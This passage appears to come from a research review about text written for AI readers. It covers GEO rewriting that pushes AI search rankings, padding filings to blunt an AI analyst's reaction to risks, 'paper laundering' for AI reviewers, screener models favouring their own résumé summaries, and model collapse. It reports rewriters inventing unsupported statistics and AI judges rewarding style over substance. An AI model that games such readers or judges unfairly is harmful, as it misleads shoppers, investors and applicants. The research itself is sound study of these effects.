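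FeatGEO also uses an AI grader to score each version for quality, and the most visible version sometimes isn't the one with the highest score. For one question about education, the most visible version got 23.7% of the answer and scored 87.8 for quality, while the best-scoring version got 92.7 for quality but only 8.4% of the answer. The more visible version used more quotations and a more authoritative tone, while the better-scoring one used more lists. On food, pages could gain visibility with very little loss of quality. The trade-off in the education example resembles harmful drift, but only an AI grader judged the quality.

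### Engines on the live web

Aggarwal and colleagues tested their tactics on Perplexity, a commercial engine, by uploading the pages as files for 200 questions. Adding quotations raised the position-adjusted share from 24.1% to 29.1%. Citing sources raised it to 26.8% but lowered the AI-graded impression from 24.7 to 19.0, so a tactic that improves one measure of visibility can worsen another.

In a larger test, Kong, Wang and colleagues put real web pages online for 80 invented brands (*Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, 2026). Each brand had six versions of one product page, an original made from a template and five rewrites that each used a different GEO method. The specifications were the same in all six versions, and the prices were almost the same. The researchers gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok the addresses and asked them to read all six pages and rank the products. They also gave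 the text directly to several other models. If the wording made no difference, each version would come first about 17% of the time.

| AI reader | Original came first | CORE's rewrite came first |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-6) | 2.5% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Thinking | 10.0% | 66.3% |
| Grok (Expert mode) | 0.0% | 67.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, text only | 2.5% | 82.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, text only | 44.9% | 2.6% |

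CORE, the most successful method, keeps revising the text it adds until a model ranks the product higher. It had some advantages in this test, because its last rounds of revision used ChatGPT's own rankings and three of the study's researchers had helped to develop it. All five methods were also allowed to rewrite the customer reviews, which an honest shop couldn't do.

Claude usually ranked CORE's version last, so current models don't all favor the same version. The three live engines agreed on the best product for only 49% to 66% of brands. The order of the addresses also affected the rankings. With equal prices, Gemini ranked CORE first for 82.5% of brands when the order was random, but for only 24% and 29% in two fixed orders, so Gemini's preference for CORE is much less certain than the table suggests.

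The rewrites that added statistics show how this can hurt people. A checking program flagged all 80 of these descriptions for numbers that the product's specifications didn't support, such as an "18% improvement in heat retention". The rewriter's instructions had allowed hypothetical data. Three researchers checked a sample of 50 descriptions from all five methods, and their majority verdict matched the program's every time. ChatGPT still ranked the pages with added statistics third on average and the honest originals fifth. A shopper could like a page with unsupported numbers and still be worse off for believing it.

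### What the evidence establishes

Even Kong and colleagues didn't test whether an engine would find the pages, because they supplied the addresses. Martinez describes one experiment that included this step, SAGEO Arena, in which rewritten pages competed with about 171,000 other documents. Rewriting the body text cut a page's appearances in the top 20 results by about 9%, and its final citations by 6%. As in the kettle example, a rewrite can help a page in the answer but make it harder to find in the search. SAGEO Arena is a laboratory system, so the size of the loss may differ in commercial engines.

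Martinez concludes from 45 studies, with high confidence, that changing a page can change how an engine uses it once the engine has retrieved it. At that point, how well the page answers the question and how near the top of the engine's list it appears matter most. He has low confidence that any legitimate technique lastingly improves a page's chances of being found across several engines, and very low confidence that citation scores predict clicks or sales.

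Individual tactics do poorly in broader tests. C-SEO Bench, another study in the survey, tested methods of rewriting pages on different kinds of content, and only three of 54 combinations of method and subject showed a significant gain. The gains shrank as more competing pages used the same methods.

Comparing percentages from different studies is risky too. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Last Choice*, point out that one method may only append a short phrase while another rewrites the whole page, so a higher score could simply reflect more freedom to edit. They propose that every test specify which part of a page a method may change, what kind of change it may make and what must stay the same. They also want researchers to report visibility separately from how well the engine does its job. Their paper contains no new results.

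### What the industry recommends

Businesses that sell or promote GEO sound more certain. ThriveStack, a vendor, says in its glossary that the first experiment proved that adding statistics raises visibility by 41%. In the paper, the gain was 31% for statistics and 41% for quotations. Everything-PR, a public relations site, defines GEO as making a brand easy for AI engines "to find, understand and name", without mentioning human visitors to the page.

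Some of ThriveStack's recommendations, such as publishing original research and cutting "marketing fluff", would also help people. Its advice to use technical vocabulary is more doubtful. Technical terms raised a page's share by 18% in the first experiment, but they would make the page harder to read for customers who don't know them.

The failures of simple tactics in C-SEO Bench support Google's advice that site owners needn't write in a special way. But in the test by Kong and colleagues, Google's Gemini ranked the plain original fifth of six on average, so wording can affect a Google model that is given the pages directly. That doesn't show that rewriting a page would help it in Google's search results. A site owner who wants a numerical target could use a page score, and *Scoring Without the Engine* (2026) tests one designed to resist manipulation.

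### Does clear structure serve both readers?

The case against worrying about GEO is that much the same qualities make a page useful to engines and to people. Someone with a question wants a page that answers it early, in a sensible order and without padding, and the same qualities should help a model find a passage to cite. Martinez recommends pages that are relevant, comprehensive, verifiable and clearly structured.

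Several results fit this view. *VoteGEO-Bench* (2026) tested 11 ways of rewriting text to make political parties in the United States and Japan more visible. Changes to structure produced significant gains in all nine combinations of engine and measure, changes to the argument in seven, and changes to style in only two. Sourirajan and colleagues found that making the page more concise was the best single tactic with gpt-oss-120b, raising the page's share from 20.0% to 23.4%. With their other engine, a Llama model, the gain was less than a percentage point.

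But changing a page's structure doesn't reliably work either. Formatting alone had weak effects in the largest controlled experiment in Martinez's survey, which had 252,000 trials. A rule can also suit both AI engines and people up to a point, then stop suiting one of them. AutoGEO's rule to cover a topic comprehensively might improve a thin page, but on a page about kettles it could put a long history of limescale before the instructions. A visitor would have to scroll to find the instructions, while the engine could still pick out the three sentences it needs.

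Whether people gain or lose when a page is rewritten for AI search has to be tested with people, but there appears to be no published test in which visitors compared a rewritten page with the original. The human reviewers in the study by Kong and colleagues checked numbers and didn't say which page they preferred.

The nearest evidence is about traffic. In one study that Martinez reviewed, a site changed some of its pages to attract AI engines, and visits from ChatGPT to those pages grew 5.7-fold. Visits to the unchanged pages grew 3.5-fold over the same period because more people were using ChatGPT. After allowing for that growth, the researchers estimated that the changes had multiplied visits by 1.82, but a placebo test couldn't rule out chance (p = 0.16). Even a real increase wouldn't prove that the pages had become better to read, since people click before they read them.

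A small test on readers can be useful. Miletić and Falk used only 100 pairs of passages, with two raters for each, to compare polished research writing with the originals. The same design would work for web pages, with two additions. Visitors should arrive with a question to answer, so that researchers can time them on each version and check their answers. The comparison should also include an AI-polished control page, because researchers could otherwise mistake a dislike of machine prose for harm from GEO.

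## Writing filings, résumés and papers that machines screen

A writer can lose an investor, an interview or a publication when a program marks down a company's annual report, a job application or a research paper. That is a stronger reason to adapt than website owners have, who may lose some visitors when an AI search engine leaves out a page. The best evidence that writers do adapt comes from Cao and colleagues, who studied US company filings.

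### Company filings and the 2011 word list

Companies listed in the United States file annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which publishes them online. Until 2017, the SEC also published a log of downloads. Cao and colleagues counted a download as a machine's if a web crawler made it, or if the same internet address fetched the filings of more than 50 companies that day. By this measure, machine downloads rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016, and their share of all downloads rose from 39% to 78%.

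A download doesn't prove that a program analyzed the text. But when the researchers matched the busiest addresses to investment firms, five of the top ten were hedge funds that trade by algorithm, such as Two Sigma and Citadel. To estimate how many machine readers a company would expect for a new filing, they averaged the machine downloads of its filings from roughly the year before, so the new filing's wording couldn't affect the estimate.

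Companies that expected more machine readers formatted their filings in a more machine-friendly way, for example with tags that mark where a table begins and ends. A rise of one standard deviation in expected machine downloads was associated with a rise of up to 0.24 standard deviations in machine readability. Human downloads showed no such link, and in some versions of the test, more human downloads were associated with less machine-friendly formatting. Cao and colleagues suggest that some formats made for machines could be hard for people to read.

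Wording is harder to study, because a company's tone also depends on how its business is doing. The researchers therefore used the release of a new word list, which changed how machines read filings but not how people did. Analysts had long measured a document's tone by counting negative words from a general-purpose Harvard dictionary, but many of those words, such as "liability", are neutral in finance. In 2011 Loughran and McDonald published a list made for financial documents, which became the leading one for algorithms. If companies write for algorithms, those with many machine readers should have begun to avoid the new list's negative words after 2011, with no similar change for the Harvard words.

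After 2011, each standard deviation increase in a filing's expected machine downloads went with a further drop of 0.09 to 0.11 percentage points in the share of words on the new negative list. The average share was 1.63%, or about 490 words in a 30,000-word report, so a drop of that size is roughly 30 words. The share of words on Harvard's negative list didn't fall. Before 2011, the share of words on the new list had moved in parallel at companies with many and few machine readers, so an older trend is unlikely to explain the drop.

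"Restatement", "misstatement" and "restructuring" were among the words that declined most. Words in this group became 10% to 35% less frequent, but that comparison covers all companies, regardless of how much machines read their filings. The earlier period also includes the 2008 financial crisis, so companies may have had less bad news to report afterwards.

The 2023 version of Cao and colleagues' study adds a second test using BERT, a language model available since 2018. BERT considers each word's context, so a company can't improve its score just by avoiding the words on a list. The results also support attributing the fall in measured negativity to machine readers. The relationship was stronger at companies that needed outside financing, which gain more from a favourable tone, and at companies with a low risk of lawsuits, which have less to fear from it. NBER's *Corporate Reporting in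 the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a summary of the original working paper, concludes that managers "specifically consider machine readers". Download counts don't show what managers were thinking, but the differences between companies make a deliberate choice more plausible.

This is strong evidence for the second of the three links, that writers change their text for AI readers. It doesn't show that people lose by the change, because no investors compared the original and changed wording. An investor may miss a warning if a company replaces "restatement" with a vaguer phrase, but an equally clear phrase would do no harm.

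The study did find one cost to investors who read without machines. After a filing appeared, the gap between the prices at which investors could buy and sell the company's shares widened more if the company had many machine readers. Each additional standard deviation of expected machine downloads added 0.14 percentage points, about 19% of the median gap. Such gaps tend to widen when some traders know more than others, and Cao and colleagues attribute the change to machines' faster reading. Slower investors would face this disadvantage even if companies didn't adapt their writing for machines.

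A company that doesn't adapt its filings risks a worse automated score than a rival with the same accounts. If algorithmic investors then pay less for its shares, its shareholders lose, and so does the company if it needs to raise money.

### Filings since language models became common

A company may be able to look better to a language model by adding unrelated text to its filings, even if it discloses every risk. In *Reading Is Not Using*, Liu and Liu (2026) inserted a risk, such as a large settlement payment, into the filings of 12 companies and asked models for an investment judgement as they added more and more unrelated text around it. In a filing of 2,000 tokens, the risk raised their main model's probability of recommending a sale by 3.2 percentage points. By 32,000 tokens, it had no measurable effect, though even at 128,000 tokens the model could state the risk correctly for all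 12 companies when asked directly.

The same thing happened with real disclosures in 20 complete annual reports. The risk's effect on the models' judgement lasted longer in more capable models, but it could still fade. A company might therefore soften an AI analyst's reaction more by lengthening its report than by using gentler words. Liu and Liu tested only the AI readers, so it is unknown whether any company does this.

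Companies also use AI to write. *More Than Human*, a study of earnings calls from 2015 to 2024, used language models to estimate how much of the wording was AI-generated. That wording was more positive than the rest, as one might expect from the filings study. But managers with stronger reasons to mislead investors used less of it, and calls with more of it were associated with smaller errors in analysts' forecasts and narrower gaps between buying and selling prices. So a more positive tone doesn't necessarily leave investors worse informed. However, the companies using AI to write weren't necessarily writing for AI readers, so the study can't show what happens when a company tunes its wording to an algorithm's score.

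### Résumés that match the screener

Employers can use the same models to screen résumés that applicants use to write them. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* tested what happens then, using 2,245 résumés that job seekers had written before AI writing tools were common:

1. The researchers removed the short summary from the top of each résumé.
2. A language model read the rest and wrote a new summary of ordinary length.
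3. The same model, now acting as the screener, saw only the two summaries, in random order, and picked the stronger one.

The measure of bias is a difference between two rates:

bias = how often the screener picks its own summary − how often it picks the human one

Eight of the nine models favoured their own summaries, by 26% to 98%. Some of that could reflect better writing, so the researchers used a regression to adjust for features such as length, tone, grammar and overlap with the rest of the résumé. The regression gives a coefficient β for text that the screener wrote itself, which converts to

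adjusted bias = e^β / (1 + e^β) − 1 / (1 + e^β)

For the five larger models, the adjusted bias was 67% to 82%. GPT-4o's 82% means that, given its own summary and a human one with the same measured features, it would pick its own 91% of the time and the human one 9% of the time, a difference of 82 percentage points.

The adjustment can't capture everything that makes a summary good. The two summaries could also differ in their facts, because the model never saw the original it was replacing. To address this, the researchers had the models polish the original summaries instead. The bias was smaller overall but still exceeded 90% for some models.

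They also recruited 18 people to compare summaries without knowing who had written them. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B tended to choose their own summary even when people had judged the human-written one better. This is evidence for the first link, that AI readers and people have different preferences, though only three people judged each type of comparison.

Most of the advantage that models give their own writing over human writing probably comes from a general AI preference for model-written text, rather than self-preference. When DeepSeek compared its own summaries with other models', its adjusted bias towards its own was only 12% to 15.5%. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own, and Llama showed little preference either way. An applicant might therefore gain nearly as much by using a different model from the employer's as by using the same one.

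### Four interviews for ten résumés

To estimate the effect on hiring, the researchers simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. In each run, five candidates appeared twice, once with a human-written summary and once with a summary written by the screener, and the screener chose four of the ten résumés. An unbiased screener would pick two of each kind on average. Across occupations, résumés with the screener's own summary were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist. The advantage was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting, and smallest in fields such as agriculture.

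It isn't clear how many places that is. If "60% more likely" is a ratio, model-written summaries would fill about 2.5 of the four places and human ones about 1.5. But the paper also uses "more likely" for differences in percentage points, and a 60-point difference in the share of places would give model-written summaries 3.2 places and human ones 0.8.

Unlike the simulated pool, a real applicant pool doesn't contain each person twice, and many real applicants already use AI. The simulation also had no candidates who used a different model from the employer's, so it can't show how much using the same model matters. If every applicant used a model whose writing the screener rated highly, most of the advantage would disappear.

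Until then, applicants who write their own résumés lose out, even though their résumés are no worse than before. Employers also lose when they miss a stronger candidate. But using a model to write a résumé doesn't necessarily make it worse for people. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* cites research by Wiles and colleagues in which algorithmic writing help improved résumés and increased hiring.

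The researchers also tried two remedies. Telling the screener to ignore whether a human or an AI had written the summary cut GPT-4o's bias from 82% to 61%, and Llama's from 79% to 30%. Adding two small models to the screener and taking a majority vote cut GPT-4o's bias to 30%. But adding two models that voted at random would halve the bias to 41%, so much of the improvement could come from making the decision more random. That is fairer to people who write their own résumés, but it doesn't help an employer find the best candidate.

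### What readers think of edited research writing

For research papers, several experiments have put model-edited text in front of people. In the pilot by Miletić and Falk, the average ratings on a scale from −2 to 2, where positive numbers favour the text that GPT-3.5 had polished, were:

- clarity: 0.44
- excitement: 0.25
- authenticity: 0.12
- trustworthiness: 0.08, which isn't statistically significant

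These preferences are modest, and some raters clearly favoured the human versions for authenticity and trustworthiness. Before the test, Miletić and Falk had removed passages in which the model had left obvious traces. The averages therefore reflect polishing that went reasonably well, and an author who pastes in the output unread may do worse.

In *LLM or Human?*, 69 people with backgrounds in machine learning or related fields rated abstracts as well as choosing between them. The edited and fully model-written versions both came from a small Llama model. The study reports that readers rated edited abstracts best and fully model-written ones worst. The average ratings, also on a scale from −2 to 2, support that only in part:

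| Abstract | Trust, source hidden | Trust, source disclosed | Clarity, source hidden | Clarity, source disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.98 |
| Edited by the model | 0.28 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.38 |
| Written by the model | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 1.04 |

Readers trusted the edited abstracts most and the fully model-written ones least when they knew the source. With the source hidden, the order was reversed, but none of the three trust ratings differed significantly from neutral, and readers showed no significant preference among the three versions.

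Participants who had to guess an abstract's source were right in 35 of 98 cases, about the rate expected by chance, and recognized only 3 of the 33 fully model-written abstracts. The ranking in the study's summary therefore seems to depend largely on readers knowing the source.

*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial that came closer to real publishing. In the trial, 297 people with a background in computer science edited abstracts for an imaginary conference. Some started from the original abstract of a published paper, and others from one that GPT-4o had written from excerpts of the paper. Three reviewers then compared each edited abstract with the published one and decided by majority whether to accept it. Participants earned a bonus if their abstract was accepted.

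When editors didn't know where their abstract came from, reviewers accepted 73.0% of those that had started as human text and 70.6% of those that had started as GPT-4o's. The difference isn't statistically significant, but with about 225 abstracts in each group, the true difference could be anywhere from roughly 11 points in favour of the human text to 6 points in favour of the model's. Editors changed the model's abstracts less, by an average of 245 characters compared with 310 for the human ones, partly because they found them more readable. However, editors with doctorates changed the model's abstracts more than the human ones.

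Acceptance was highest, at 77.3%, when editors knew that a model had written their abstract, though this difference wasn't significant either. The trial shows that a model's draft can be a reasonable starting point, but it didn't test whether reviewers would accept an unedited draft, because people had edited every abstract.

These experiments suggest that research writing done with a model's help is usually no worse for readers and can be clearer. But nobody had optimized these texts for an AI reviewer, so the experiments don't test the third link, whether people lose by such optimization.

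### AI reviewers and confident prose

Authors now have a reason to optimize their papers for AI reviewers. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, examined 75,800 reviews for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, of which a detector had classed 21% as AI-generated. Conferences disagree about whether to allow AI reviews. ICLR permitted reviewers to use language models, and AAAI supplied AI reviews alongside human ones. ICML rejected 497 papers after hidden marks in the files it sent out exposed reviewers who had used a model despite agreeing not to.

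*Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested how a paper's style affects such reviews. Claude Opus 5 wrote a confident and a cautious version of each of 504 ICLR submissions, half of them accepted. The confident version used more words like "clearly" and the cautious one more phrases like "appears to", while the methods and results stayed the same. Six models reviewed each version separately. The table shows the share of papers for which each version scored higher.

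| AI reviewer | Confident version higher | Cautious version higher | Same score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 37% |
| Gemma3 | 52% | 9% | 39% |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 55% |
| GLM4.7 | 55% | 19% | 26% |

All six models gave higher scores to the confident versions, and the difference was significant for each. With a pass mark of 4.5 out of 10, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted the confident version and rejected the cautious one for 21.0% of the papers, and done the reverse for 2.8%.

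However, the cautious versions differed from the original papers much more than the confident ones did. The originals had 1.5 hedging expressions per 1,000 words, the confident versions 0.8 and the cautious versions 13.6. All six models scored the cautious versions below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma3 scored the confident versions above them. The main effect is therefore a penalty for heavy hedging, and an author who already hedges a normal amount may gain little by sounding surer.

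Hedging also changes what a sentence claims, not just its style. "The method reduces errors" is a stronger claim than "the method appears to reduce errors," and a careful reviewer could reasonably take the second as a sign of weaker evidence. No people reviewed the rewritten papers, so nobody knows whether human reviewers would have penalized the hedging less.

Agreeing with human reviewers on ordinary papers doesn't seem to keep a model from favoring confident versions. Of the six models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed most closely with human reviewers' scores on the original papers, but it also had the most lopsided preference for confident versions, at about seven to one.

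### Rewriting a paper to raise its score

Baumann and colleagues tested "paper laundering", their term for rewriting a paper for an AI reviewer. An AI reviewer assessed each of 60 ICLR papers. Another model then used that review to rewrite the paper, without new experiments or human checking, and AI reviewers scored the result. Across 24 combinations of prompts and models, scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale, at a cost of about 25 cents per paper. The rewritten papers also became more similar to one another.

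Most of the changes were stylistic. The rewrites used more emphatic words, such as "robust", but also more hedges, such as "may". That seems to conflict with the penalty for hedging that Macharla Vasu and colleagues found. But the rewriting model had seen a review and may have softened claims the reviewer had criticized, so other changes could have outweighed a few extra hedges.

Some rewrites added interpretations that the experiments didn't support. If reviewers reward such additions, a paper could score higher while becoming less reliable for readers, which would be harmful drift. But Baumann and colleagues measured only the AI scores. No human experts compared the rewritten papers with the originals, so it is unclear how often the damage outweighs any gain in clarity.

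Human peer review is unreliable too. In an experiment at another conference, NeurIPS, about half of the accepted papers would have received a different decision from other reviewers. Baumann and colleagues reply that human errors are scattered and partly cancel out, while AI reviewers tend to make the same errors. In their tests, AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. A rewrite that raises one AI reviewer's score is therefore likely to raise the scores other AI reviewers give.

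They also report that human scores predicted ICLR's final decisions better than AI scores did. That is weaker evidence, because the conference used the human reviews to make those decisions.

If AI scores count, authors who hedge heavily are at a disadvantage unless they adapt, even when their results really are uncertain. If they drop hedges that the evidence calls for, readers get a more confident account than the results justify.

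Authors whose English sounds less native seem to lose little with AI reviewers. Macharla Vasu and colleagues also rewrote the 504 papers in styles typical of native and non-native writers, without grammatical errors, and none of the six models showed a significant preference. Three of the models clearly favoured the native style when told to give weight to language, so the difference was large enough to notice. Human reviewers may be less even-handed. In an earlier experiment Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite, people tended to rate the same research lower when its abstract sounded less native, though the evidence was preliminary.

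## Training new models on text that machines wrote or selected

When an author rewrites an abstract for an AI reviewer, or a shop rewrites a page for AI search, the new text can also affect later models. If a developer collects it for training, the next model learns from its wording, and that model's output may in turn help train another. Over several rounds, some ways of writing disappear by chance, while others spread or disappear because of how a ranking system or filter selects text.

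Chance alone can remove a rare form. If a form makes up a share *p* of a model's output, the probability that it is missing from *M* independent draws is

P(missing) = (1 − *p*)^*M*

A word with a frequency of 0.001 has about a 0.37 chance of being absent from a random sample of 1,000 words, and a 0.007 chance with 5,000. A simple model that learns only from a sample without the word can't produce it, so the word can't return without new data. Rare words are sometimes lost this way and common words almost never are, even though the process doesn't favour common words and a rare word's frequency stays the same on average from one round to the next.

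A filter that favors texts with a certain feature makes that feature more common, even if it was rare at first. Random loss can make text less varied, but only selection by an AI reader pushes it toward what that reader rewards. Models trained on their own output might also come to write in a way that AI readers prefer, but the readers' scores wouldn't have caused the change. Model collapse is therefore not enough to establish the second link, that optimization moves text toward the version AI readers prefer.

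### The first collapse experiments

In the basic experiment, a model generates text, a new model trains on that text, and the cycle repeats. The best-known version is in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, which Shumailov and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. *Losing our Tail, Again* (Vanmassenhove, 2025) reports that the least probable content disappeared first and the models gradually converged on highly probable sequences. Also in 2024, Yanzhu Guo and colleagues looked at language in particular. They found that repeated training on earlier models' output steadily reduced the variety of words, sentence structures and meanings, especially in creative tasks (*Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, 2024).

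An earlier experiment by Vanmassenhove and colleagues found an example of such a loss. Their machine translation systems translated the English word "president" into French as the masculine *président* too often and the feminine *présidente* too rarely. When the researchers trained systems repeatedly on machine output, the feminine plural *présidentes* vanished. Translation systems tend to pick the most probable wording, which puts rare forms at a disadvantage in every round, so chance probably wasn't the only cause.

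The main objection to these experiments is that they discarded the human text. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) describes a simple remedy from later research: keep some of the human data and add the generated data to it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued for this approach in 2024.

Keeping the original human text in the training data prevents forms that only people use from disappearing, though they still become rarer. If each round adds as much model-written text as there was human text at the start, human text makes up 1/(*t* + 1) of the total after *t* rounds, or 10% after nine. A form that only people use is then a tenth as common as before, but a new model can still learn it.

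The dispute isn't entirely over. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Dongxin Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) cites a study that found strong collapse even when only a small fraction of the data was synthetic. It also cites a paper that counted eight definitions of model collapse, so some of the disagreement may be about what the term means.

### Drift and selection in a solvable model

Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, replaces language models with something simple enough to solve exactly. An *n*-gram model predicts the next word from the previous *n* − 1 words by counting what followed them in the text it learned from. The process repeats three steps:

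1. Fit the model to the current body of text.
2. Keep part of that text and replace the rest with the model's output.
3. Treat the result as the new body of text.

When a sequence is not in its training data, the model drops the oldest word and predicts from a shorter context. Many phrases share that shorter context, so the prose stays fluent but becomes more generic.

Riis ran this process for 12 rounds on the works of three authors, using a model that predicts each word from the previous two. The table shows how much of the original variety survived.

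| Author | Words, a quarter of the text replaced per round | Words, all replaced | Three-word sequences, a quarter replaced | Three-word sequences, all replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arthur Conan Doyle | 86% | 47% | 72% | 21% |
| Jane Austen | 85% | 45% | 66% | 17% |
| Charles Darwin | 83% | 41% | 66% | 17% |

Three-word sequences are lost more easily than single words, because all three words have to reappear in the same order. The loss isn't always harmful. When Riis added variant spellings to Austen's text, the process removed many of them, but also some correct rare words.

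Replacing less text per round slows the loss but, in Riis's theory, doesn't change where the process ends. This doesn't contradict the reply from Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who kept all the human text, because the text that Riis's process keeps already includes model output from earlier rounds.

The second part of the theory adds selection and concerns whether the text keeps patterns that a short memory can't capture. In a text that repeats 0011 forever, the last two symbols determine the next one. A model given only the last symbol learns that 0 and 1 are equally likely to come next, so its output looks like a series of coin tosses. Riis calls text "shallow" if a model with a given short memory can reproduce all its patterns, and "deep" if it can't.

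If a fifth of each new round comes from the short-memory model and the rest copies the existing mixture, each round keeps only 80% of the previous round's departure from coin tosses, and about 11% is left after ten rounds. Eventually a longer memory gives no advantage, because the text has no deeper pattern left. Riis proves that this happens whenever writers publish what is already typical, even if they look ahead before publishing. Looking ahead doesn't help if no standard favours the deeper pattern.

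A standard changes the odds of what gets published. If *p* is the model's probability of choosing a word and *w* is the chance that the text will pass the standard after that word, the word's share of published text is

*q* = *p* × *w* ÷ (the sum of *p* × *w* over all possible words)

If two words have probabilities of 60% and 40%, and pass rates of 20% and 90%, the less likely word makes up 75% of published uses. A proof checker is a standard that protects depth, because it accepts a proof only if the whole argument is valid, and the argument may be much longer than the model's memory. Tests of quality or novelty can also protect depth if they require structure that a short-memory model can't produce. Short-memory writing still erodes that structure, but selection by the standard keeps restoring it.

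Riis illustrates the difference with two matched runs of 40 rounds each. He measured depth as the extra information, in bits, that a short-memory model would need to describe a block of five symbols. Under copying, depth fell almost to zero. Under a standard, it settled at 2.57 bits, out of a possible 4.64. But Riis largely built in the second result by taking 80% of each round's new text from a deep target he had fixed in advance. The run shows that text stays deep if something keeps supplying depth, but not that any real editor or AI filter does so.

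The part of the theory that matters most for AI readers is that a model trained on published text learns *q*, the filtered probabilities, without access to the filter itself. An AI grader's preferences could therefore spread to models that had no contact with the grader. A filter need not improve the text. Riis notes that in open-ended prose, selection may just reinforce what people or editors already favour. In a test on Conan Doyle, he favoured continuations that wouldn't soon lead the model into unfamiliar sequences, and the text became more repetitive. A preference for headings or a confident tone would also change *q*, but it would add no depth, because a short-memory model can easily produce both.

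Riis's theory explains how drift and selection can work, but he doesn't claim that modern language models behave like *n*-gram models. Measuring how large either effect is in practice requires experiments on real models.

### More connectives, fewer questions

In *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language*, Liu (2026) tracked 17 features of style in five small language models as they trained on their own writing. In each round, a model wrote 3,000 short texts and trained on them, with no human text added. After ten rounds, GPT-2 used connectives such as "however" and "moreover" 126% more often, hedges 44% more and em dashes 29% more. It used 92% fewer question marks and 56% fewer passives.

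Liu groups the features by how much grammatical structure each needs and argues that those that need the most structure decline fastest. The table shows the average change in each group for the four models with full figures.

| Model | Surface markers | Simple grammar | Clause structure | Subjunctives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | +25% | −10% | −47% | −53% |
| Pythia-410M | +252% | +79% | +25% | −71% |
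| Pythia-1.4B | +200% | +50% | +131% | −44% |
| Pythia-2.8B | +345% | +51% | −3% | +4% |

Surface markers grew most in all four models, but the collapse of complex syntax in Liu's headline figures occurred mainly in GPT-2. In the largest model, clause structure and subjunctives hardly changed. The 131% for Pythia-1.4B comes almost entirely from a sharp increase in parentheses, without which it would be 12%. GPT-2 may also have produced fewer questions partly because every prompt was the opening of a statement.

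Common measures of complexity did not detect the change. By the end, GPT-2's sentences had deeper grammatical trees and its vocabulary looked more varied, so a researcher who reported only those averages would have concluded that the writing had become richer.

As a control, Liu trained GPT-2 for the same number of rounds on fresh human text. The correlation between a feature's grammatical depth and its decline was 0.04, compared with 0.37 under self-training. But the 0.37 isn't statistically significant on its own, and three shorter repeats gave only 0.09 to 0.18. The evidence for the pattern is the correlation of 0.54 across all five models together.

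The connectives and hedges that people associate with machine prose became more common even though no grader chose any of these texts. So if a new model uses "moreover" more than its predecessor, that doesn't show that an AI reader rewarded the word. The increase seems to depend on how the model samples its words. In the main runs, Liu limited each choice to the 50 most likely words or word pieces. When the model could choose from its whole vocabulary, surface markers fell by about 11% over five generations, and clause structures fell by about 27%.

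Guo and colleagues ran a similar loop with two larger models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, and found that rarity mattered more. After ten generations, the rarest quarter of sentence constructions kept 32% of its original diversity, while the most common quarter kept 88%. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, disappeared first. Irregular verb forms declined by 43%, as the models began to write "wringed" instead of "wrung".

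Liu found that frequency predicted decline only weakly. Liu's study counted different features from the study by Guo and colleagues. Liu also kept training the same model, whereas Guo and colleagues went back to the original model in every generation and changed only the data.

### Choosing which model-made text to keep

Guo and colleagues also tested whether a filter could stop the decline. They ran the loop three ways, keeping all the generated passages, a random 70%, or the 70% that a larger language model scored highest. The larger model scored each passage on whether it could use the passage to answer questions, whether the passage was consistent, and how well a summary preserved the passage's meaning.

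The main measure was how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. Human writing scored 0.43 and the starting text 0.41. Without a filter, the score rose to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Random filtering made almost no difference, with a final score of 0.33, but with the AI filter the final score was 0.48. The AI filter also cut the loss of irregular verb forms to 15%.

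This is partial evidence for the second link, because text that an AI reader selected developed differently from text selected at random. Selection by an AI reader seems to have protected the language. But the filtered text also became more consistent than human writing, so the filter may have changed the text in a new way too. Guo and colleagues didn't check whether the passages had picked up a style that the scorer rated highly, and nobody asked people to read them.

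Scoring passages one at a time also misses repetition between them. Ten paraphrases of one good explanation might all score well, although a model would learn little from the last nine. The repeated opening line in the stories from Raychev and colleagues' experiment is a similar problem.

*Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals* (Jiao and Xiong, 2026) estimates the value of a group of texts by training a small model with and without the group and comparing the model's errors on reference questions. Groups whose texts had almost the same average individual value differed widely in their value as a group.

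Choosing training data by group value raised a model's results on three text-generation tests by 16.9%, compared with 6.3% for choosing by individual value and 4.7% for choosing at random. Much of that lead came from one test, SQuAD. With groups twice as large, the gains were 9.1% for group value, 4.7% for individual value and 7.2% for random choice. Group value gave the largest gain both times, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

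In a second experiment, Jiao and Xiong paraphrased each web document once, 10 times or 50 times and compared several ways to choose among the results. They report that only methods that used relations between texts improved on the baseline. Ten paraphrases is realistic, since the developers of the Chinese model Kimi K2 rephrased some of its training text up to ten times. The experiments measured benchmark scores, so they can't show whether the models' prose became more varied or better to read.

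### How much of the web machines have written

How far any of this applies outside the laboratory depends partly on how much machine-written text developers collect. Estimates for the web vary widely:

| Estimate | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
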